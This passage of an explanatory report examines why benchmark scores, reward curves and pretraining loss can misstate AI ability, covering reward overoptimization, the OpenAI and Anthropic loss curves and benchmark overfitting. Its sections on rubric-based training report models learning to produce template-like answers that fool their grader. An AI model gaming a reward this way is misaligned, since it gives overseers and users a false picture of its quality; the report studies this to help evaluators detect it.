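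If the mismatch is real, the developer can next divide the cases into groups, as in the example with routine and rare cases, and see which groups got worse. The developer can then add training data for those groups and change the test to have the right mix.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

The reward curve in reinforcement learning can mislead in a similar way, because it can keep rising after the model starts getting worse at the job. Researchers call this overoptimization.

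In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between scores and true quality without paying people to judge every answer. They used a large reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They optimized a language model to score well with a proxy and used the large reward model to measure the true quality of its answers.

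One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original model, the true score followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also has a peak. Larger proxies and more training data improved the true score.

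Buying more preference data may be a slow way to delay the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is how far the model may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, optimizing harder no longer helps and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

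In both experiments a model replaced the human judges, which made the measurements clean but somewhat artificial. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to current practice in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions, graded by both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

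A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two judges' scores, but not why one curve falls while the other rises. It is harder to rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed. Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they had become more like templates, which supports their view that the model had learned to write what its grader scores highly.

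As a remedy, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. The final score on science questions was about 53% instead of 46%, but quality still fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

A better grader helps too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with three leading models. All three rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger grader, the score kept rising until training ended, and the three leading models rejected only 15% to 21% of the criteria newly marked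 as met.

Even then, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model covered more of the points in the rubric, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A developer who checks the reward only with a second judge using the same rubric would miss this. (Both studies come from Scale AI and used small models, so it would be good to see the results repeated elsewhere and on larger ones.)

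An imperfect reward doesn't necessarily make quality fall. If the grader gives every answer five points too many, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing the reward does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example like this and cites research in which quality rose throughout, fell from the start, or fell and then recovered. Quality declines only if the grader's errors favour the kind of answer the model is moving towards.

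The developer can plot the score from a second, better grader next to the reward. If that score falls while the reward rises, the developer can go back to the checkpoint where the score peaked, but the published score should then come from a grader that was not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 training steps of when the three judges' scores peaked.

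### What a representative loss still misses

A lower loss would not guarantee that the model does the work better, even if the developer measured it on a perfect sample of real use, with every kind of case in the right proportion.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. At every token, the evaluator gives the model the correct text so far, even if the model would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each of 100 steps, it will finish about 37% of its tasks.

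Small errors in prediction also add up over a long answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so the model makes the text about 22,000 times less likely than it should be. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes looking at coverage, which depends on how often the model underestimates the probability of a response from the data by a factor of at least $N$. Coverage matters when a developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the best, because at least one of them has to be good. In the paper's experiment on finding routes through graphs, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success when $N$ was large.

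A model can also lower its loss by predicting people's mistakes. If 70% of programmers make the same error at a certain point, the model with the lowest loss gives that error a probability of 70%. A customer who wants working code would prefer a model that gives the error a lower probability, even though its loss would be higher.

Loss and ability often improve together. Tan and colleagues found that models that compressed new technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU. Henighan and colleagues found that, after some further training, larger image models kept getting better at classifying pictures even when their loss had almost levelled off, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that a model has stopped improving. But the relationship depends on the text and the task. In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that lower loss on some kinds of text went with worse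 results on certain tasks.

Another weakness is that the loss is an average, so an error that matters a great deal to the user may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the dose of a drug, and the model's probability for the correct dose falls from 90% to 10%. The average loss rises by only 0.0002. Common words have far more influence. In one analysis by Magnusson and colleagues, 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss.

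Veličković and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a common type of language model. If such a model can copy one very long string of bits with near certainty, there must be another string, differing by as little as one bit, that it copies wrongly even though its loss is close to zero. The wrong bit makes the copy useless but barely raises the average loss, because thousands of other bits are correct. A developer can address this by separately scoring critical tokens, such as doses, account numbers and negations, and weighting them by how serious an error would be.

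A sample of text also can't show what will change once people use the model. If a support chatbot answers the easy questions, the staff will receive a harder mix, and a sample from last year will no longer represent their work. The text on the web changes too. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector for AI-written text on two of their web collections. Its estimates were flat until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose sharply. Such detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of phrases typical of chatbots followed the same pattern.

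A model's loss can make it look better than it is when the test data includes text written with its help. Once employees start writing reports with the model, new reports will contain more of the phrases the model tends to produce, and its loss on them will fall even if the reports are no more useful. The developer should therefore collect a new sample after launch, record which texts people wrote with the model's help, and plot the loss on those separately.

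## Reading the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Developers rarely release such figures, and Pachocki writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The figures form a single curve for one kind of held-out text. There are no accompanying curves for seen training data, newer data or real use, which would help readers interpret the fall in loss.

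### Why OpenAI tests on its own code

The held-out text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal source code. To avoid leaked test questions, OpenAI came to rely on internal text that it keeps out of training, according to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company that summarized how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5.

Private code guards well against leakage because web crawlers can't download it. But OpenAI's staff use its models to work on the company's code, and if records of those sessions entered a later training run, they might include parts of the held-out files. There is no sign that this happened.

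The sample is also narrow. It comes from one company, whose programmers share tools and habits, and it contains no medical advice, contracts or customer complaints. Magnusson and colleagues measured loss on hundreds of kinds of text because a model that fits one kind well may not fit the others.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki argues that the seemingly separate techniques of modern AI, each aimed at a particular ability, mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, a fall in loss should lead to new abilities. OpenAI has used the same loss measure for years, whereas task benchmarks soon become too easy.

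*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, lists approximate loss values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The probabilities below follow from these losses if the losses are per-token averages in natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability per token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
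| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Above about 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematics problems |

These small differences in loss add up across tokens. A drop of 0.15 per token, from 0.91 to 0.76, makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times more probable.

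Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objecting that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Almost anything that improved between 2022 and 2026 would line up with a falling curve, so abilities are easy to match to loss values afterwards. Experiments with smaller models provide better evidence. In them, loss predicted performance on many tasks regardless of model size, and on some of those tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

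The losses are also hard to interpret because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error. If it were 0.20, the same drop would remove only a seventh.

### The break in February 2026

METR analysed the figures two days after OpenAI released them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out an unreleased internal model.

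The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR puts the ratio at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

The slow period was also uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out less than 15 months apart. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So the sevenfold figure comes from comparing 2026 with a period when loss mostly stalled. Loss fell less than two and a half times as fast in 2026 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and possibly no faster, depending on which GPT-3.5 release one counts from.

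GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, was an exception to the stall. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so the break looks less sudden on a plot of the lowest loss achieved so far than on a plot of every model.

### Five explanations for the break

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI got better at pretraining. Mowshowitz reads the figures this way and sees improvement resuming at GPT-5.3 and continuing through GPT-6.2 to the internal model. The mathematics results support this, since a fault in how OpenAI measured loss would not help a model solve open problems. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which may explain much of their success.

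A second explanation is that the improvement is real but came from delayed projects arriving together. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as the product of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's line, and OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before. Once OpenAI solved those problems, it could apply two years of ordinary research and use the computing capacity that had built up meanwhile. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a further increase in scale.

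gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it. It fits the timing and the long stall well, and it doesn't require research itself to have become several times faster. If it is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

The third explanation is that newer training data resemble the held-out code more closely. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, raised this objection, noting that developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. The models' loss on code could then fall much faster than their loss on other text.

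The best evidence against this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 of them on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, using only text from after their training cut-offs. The three losses correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that code is completely misleading but doesn't rule out Ord's explanation. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and size affects loss on every kind of text. A strong correlation across such a range could easily hide a shift of a few hundredths at one company, which would be significant because OpenAI's loss has dropped by only about 0.15 since GPT-4.

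The fourth possibility is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer divides the file into 960 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 per token. That difference equals almost two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

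The switch came in 2024, however, so it can't by itself have caused a drop in 2026. It more likely hid some earlier progress and made the first part of the line too flat. If so, correcting for it would shrink the break but not remove it.

OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, and Ord worried that the measurement method might have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. All the models predicted the same files, so unusually easy or hard files would affect every score. If the change in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 0.2 across files, a sample of 50 independent files gives a standard error of 0.028, and chance would rarely produce a drop of 0.11. With only ten independent files, the standard error would be 0.063 and the same drop would be unconvincing. Files from one project often resemble each other, which would widen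 the margin of error.

Overall, the evidence suggests that pretraining really did improve after a long stall. It is much weaker on how large the improvement was and whether it extends equally to text other than code.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could settle the question about tokenizers by using data it already has to report loss per byte instead of per token. It could also publish the change in loss for each file, without releasing the code, so that outsiders could calculate the margin of error.

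OpenAI could test whether the training data have grown more like the held-out code by scoring the same 13 models on other private text, such as internal memos and code licensed from an unrelated company. If the break appears in all of these samples, the models have become better at prediction in general, but if it appears only in OpenAI's own code, leakage or a growing similarity to that code is more likely. Each sample needs its own before-and-after comparison, because reducing the loss by 0.1 may be much harder on one kind of text than on another.

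A backlog is harder to distinguish from faster research, since both would lower the loss on every sample. To tell them apart, OpenAI could train a series of small models with the same amount of compute, using the best methods and data it had in each year. If the methods from 2024 and 2025 produce clear gains at that size, OpenAI had a backlog of improvements it hadn't yet used in a large training run. If most of the gain comes from methods developed in 2026, research has probably sped up.

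### Similar loss, different ability

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's September 2026 version of the index puts them at 129 and 147, with 90% intervals that are far apart.

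Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, but a base model's loss is measured before that training begins. Mowshowitz identifies two other pairs with similar losses whose scores differ even more.

| Models with similar loss | Earlier model's ECI | Later model's ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 129 | 147 | 18 |
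| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 138 | 159 | 21 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126 | 153 | 27 |

A flat loss curve is therefore no evidence that a company's models have stopped improving. But developers may have trained for the benchmarks that make up ECI, so some of these points could come from overfitting. We can't tell how many from base-model loss, because it stays the same whether later training taught the model something useful or only how to pass tests.

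Ivanov estimated how much ability rises without any change in loss. For the 19 open-weight models, a formula of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + 6.9 \times \text{years}$$

fitted the scores well ($R^2 = 0.90$). At a fixed loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that pace would have remained if loss had stood still. Looking at only one company's models can change the estimate considerably, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

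### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This made how to read the loss a practical question, because such a limit makes sense only if loss is a good guide to what the finished models can do.

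Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica reports that Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

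Ivanov adds that a developer might raise a model's measured loss on purpose. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. This would be the reverse of benchmark overfitting, because it would make the model look worse than it is.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's figures. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That roughly fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up after a stall. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so something that affected both companies may also have contributed.

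The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly because they come from different datasets. A lower loss at one company may only mean that its text is more predictable. The slopes of the curves can't be compared directly either, since equal improvements in two models could lower the loss by 0.05 on repetitive code and by 0.10 on more varied text. For a fair comparison, an outside organization could measure the loss per byte of both companies' models on text it keeps private.

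### Why capability indices show no break

If better prediction leads to greater ability, benchmark scores should also have started rising faster around February 2026. According to Techkoll, METR reported in a research note of 5 December that it found no such acceleration in ECI or in its own capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or check an answer. Both indices let models use output flexibly, so scores can rise because models use it better, even if the base model hardly changes. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. Better base models might account for 2 of those points in 2025 and 8 in 2026, with better use of output accounting for the rest. The loss curve would then bend sharply while the index kept rising in a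 straight line.

METR presents this as a possible explanation in one of its notes, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from the first to the second.

The dates of earlier breaks do support the idea of two separate sources. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In a recent comment in the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this speedup happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

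Two less interesting explanations are also possible. A faster pace may be hard to see in ECI scores so far. If the pace had risen from 14 to 20 points a year in February, scores in November would be only 4.5 points above the old trend, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from 156 to 161. Or the newer models may have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at anything the indices measure.

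An evaluator could test METR's explanation by running OpenAI's older and newer models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output, such as 200 tokens per answer. If better base models drove much of the progress in 2026, scores under that limit should rise noticeably faster after February. If the scores follow the old trend, the loss curve probably exaggerates how much progress in general ability has sped up.

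## Deciding how much of the gap is due to overfitting

The earlier checks show how many points of a gap come from leaked questions, lucky selection, an unrealistic environment or a poor grader. To estimate how much of the gap is due to overfitting, an evaluator also has to consider other causes, then compare the gap for older and newer models.

### Other causes of a gap

If real cases are harder than test cases, every model should lose a similar number of points, including models whose developers never looked at the benchmark. The ranking should also stay much the same, as it did in the ImageNet replication. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgments with those of people in published experiments. It found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and concludes that difficulty depends more on the experiment than on the model. But a loss that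 all current models share doesn't rule out overfitting, since competing developers often train for the same benchmarks, so a model from before the benchmark became popular is a better control.

Some benchmarks never measured the ability their makers had in mind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers compared results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. A paper without evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. But some weaknesses are easy to see, as in AIME, a mathematics contest that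 bans calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

When a benchmark measures the wrong thing, the gap exists from the first models tested, before anyone has had time to tune for the benchmark. Its scores may also track scores on tests of a different ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found an example in BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, but a model can get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. The models' accuracy ranking on BBQ was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

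A gap can also arise without overfitting, because training can leave a model's behaviour undetermined on cases that the test doesn't cover. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting parameters, can be enough to cause these differences. A developer can check for this by training several copies with different seeds. If they all score about 85% on the test but range from 40% to 60% in use, the test scores don't show which copies are better in use.

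Sometimes the model can do the work but people don't get good results from it. In the medical trial described earlier, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. When this happens, results vary widely between users of the same model, and an experienced user who repeats the failed requests often succeeds.

A company that judges AI by the company's total output can easily mistake slow adoption for a performance gap. A model that halves the time a task takes will save only 5% of the time spent on such tasks if staff use it for one in ten of them. This could partly explain Sutskever's puzzle about models that score well but have little economic effect. If slow adoption is the cause, the judged samples of the model's work will look good, but the usage logs will show that few people use it.

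### Failures that an average hides

A model that answers 97% of questions correctly may still be too unreliable for work that has to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the four questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

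Each model answered every question six times. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. If $c$ of the six were right, that chance is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A question with five right answers out of six gets an ordinary score of 83% but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

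The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Lower-ranked models dropped more. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 answers would all be right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when four answers to the same question had to be right, so asking it again would rarely have helped. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

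Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A company that wants a model to count objects in photographs therefore can't expect longer reasoning to solve the problem.

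These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The results also don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the study didn't measure how consistent they were. But the results do show that unreliability can produce a large gap without overfitting. Running sampled requests several times, as suggested earlier, will reveal failures that happen only some of the time.

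### Comparing an older model with a newer one

To estimate how much training for the benchmark could have contributed to the gap, an evaluator can compare a newer model with an older one whose developer did not train for the benchmark. The evaluator needs a test score and a measure of real-world performance for both models.

| Invented example | Test score | Success in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
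| Older, untargeted model | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Newer model | 85 | 45 | 40 |
| Change | +25 | +5 | +20 |

The growth of the gap is the improvement on the test minus the improvement in use:

$$(85-60)-(45-40)=20.$$

Targeting the benchmark could explain these 20 points, but not the 20-point gap that already existed with the older model. So at most half of the present gap comes from overfitting, unless the older developer tuned for the benchmark a little. In that case, some of the original gap could be overfitting too.

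People often give a better model harder work, which lowers its success rate. To compare the two models fairly, the evaluator should run both on the same saved requests with the same harness, and have the same judges grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Even then, a ceiling on performance in use could produce most of the growth. If half of the requests leave out information that no model could guess, the highest possible success rate is 50%, and the newer model reduced its avoidable failures from 10 in every 100 requests to 5. On the test, it reduced its failures from 40 to 15, a cut of 62.5%. The same cut in use would have raised its success rate to about 46%, only a point above its actual result, so overfitting would explain almost none of the growth. The evaluator can check for such a ceiling by asking skilled people to attempt the requests with the same information.

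A ceiling on test scores has the opposite effect. If faulty tasks make it impossible to score above 85% honestly, the test may understate the newer model's improvement and therefore the growth of the gap.

The calculation also assumes that the test and the real tasks are equally difficult, or at least that better models gain as many points on one as on the other. That may be wrong if the real work consists mostly of very easy and very hard tasks, because a moderate improvement changes the result on few of them. Comparing the scores of several untargeted models can help. Suppose four of them score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the test and 33, 40, 47 and 54 in use. Every 10 points on the test then correspond to 7 in use, so an untargeted model that scores 85 should succeed about 57.5% of the time. The newer model's 45% is 12.5 points below that. The other 7.5 points of growth in the gap come from the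 difference between the two scales.

This correction works best if some of the untargeted models score nearly as high as the new one. Otherwise the evaluator has to extend the line beyond the data, where the relationship may no longer be linear.

The calculation combines four scores, so its sampling error is also larger than that of a single score. With 500 test questions and 400 real requests per model, the 20-point result has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, usually less if both models get the same tasks.

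*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, makes this type of comparison, but between two sets of test tasks rather than between a test and real use. It has 46 tasks from October 2025 and 38 from April 2026. If developers had tuned for the October set, newer models should have improved more on it than on the April set. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the extra improvement, averaged by model family, ranged from −5.8 points for Gemini to +2.9 for GPT. The overall interval was wide and included zero, so the comparison neither found overfitting nor ruled it out. Models could also have had an advantage on either set, because the October tasks had been public longer but only the April tasks had published solutions.

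### Evidence that overfitting plays a large part

If better scores came mainly from general ability, progress should speed up on untargeted and popular tests at the same time. In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures, but the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, kept rising at its old rate after reasoning models arrived.

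*WeirdML* has models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. A model gets five submissions, and its code must run within two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The benchmark's maker has kept the details of 13 newer tasks private, which makes leakage and close imitation difficult. Epoch suggests that progress on the benchmark may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no external tools.

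The result does suggest that training helps more with the kinds of tasks developers train models on. All three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. But WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic scoring, so ease of checking can't fully explain the result.

The WeirdML result is weaker evidence of overfitting. WeirdML wouldn't measure improvements in tool use, which are valuable to people who give the model tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

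Results on obscure programming languages at first looked like much stronger evidence. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in five deliberately awkward languages, even with feedback from failed attempts. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GitHub has at least 340 times as many public projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any of these languages, and AI developers have little reason to train models for them.

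The results were different when Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test on four of the five languages. This time, the models could edit files and run their programs as often as they liked before submitting an answer.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Average in four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|
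| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

In the first study, GPT-5.4 xhigh had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages. Its low scores there were therefore mostly due to the test conditions and are not good evidence that it had learned only to pass popular tests. The strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79.

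Preparation helped some of the weaker models a lot. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own, 12 with written advice based on how a stronger model had worked, and 64 with a small library of helper code. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. An organization that uses an unfamiliar in-house language could therefore blame a model for failures that better tools would prevent, though the tools won't help every model much.

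The differences between models are still striking. Kimi K2.5 was within 3 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but more than 75 points behind in the obscure languages. Benchmark-targeted training could explain the contrast, but so could underspecification or a limit on SWE-bench scores caused by its faulty tasks. Kimi also scored well below GPT-5.4 xhigh on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (50.8% to 75.1%), so some popular benchmarks already showed part of the difference. All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the results may not apply to their successors.

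### Evidence that it plays a small part

Models that do well on one test of ability usually do well on others. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on a knowledge test often agreed with rankings on a reasoning test about as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests agreed with each other. If each developer had mainly overfitted its models to a few favourite benchmarks, the rankings should have varied more from test to test.

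This agreement has other causes besides general ability. Desai and colleagues found that the way a benchmark scores answers, for example with a language model as the judge, predicted agreement better than the concept it was meant to measure. The models with known sizes also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the single factor behind many benchmark scores is largely a proxy for size. A mix of small and large models will show strong agreement even if the scores of similar-sized models are unreliable.

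Correlations can also be high despite a good deal of overfitting. If true ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and overfitting inflates their scores by amounts unrelated to ability with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between score and ability is still 0.97. Inflation shared equally by all the models wouldn't affect the correlation, just as it wouldn't affect the ImageNet ranking.

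Comparisons with data from a different source are better evidence because they include cases outside the benchmark. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested many image classifiers on both their original data and shifted data, including satellite and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on the shifted data too, and the results often fell close to a line. More training or different settings mostly moved a model along that line, so gains on the test usually carried over to the shifted data.

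The relationship was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a set of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that incorrect labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse it, so that the model with the better test score does worse on shifted data. These studies mostly concern image classifiers, whereas developers of language models can choose training material to match a benchmark much more directly. An evaluator should therefore plot the scores for the models and work in question to check whether the relationship holds.

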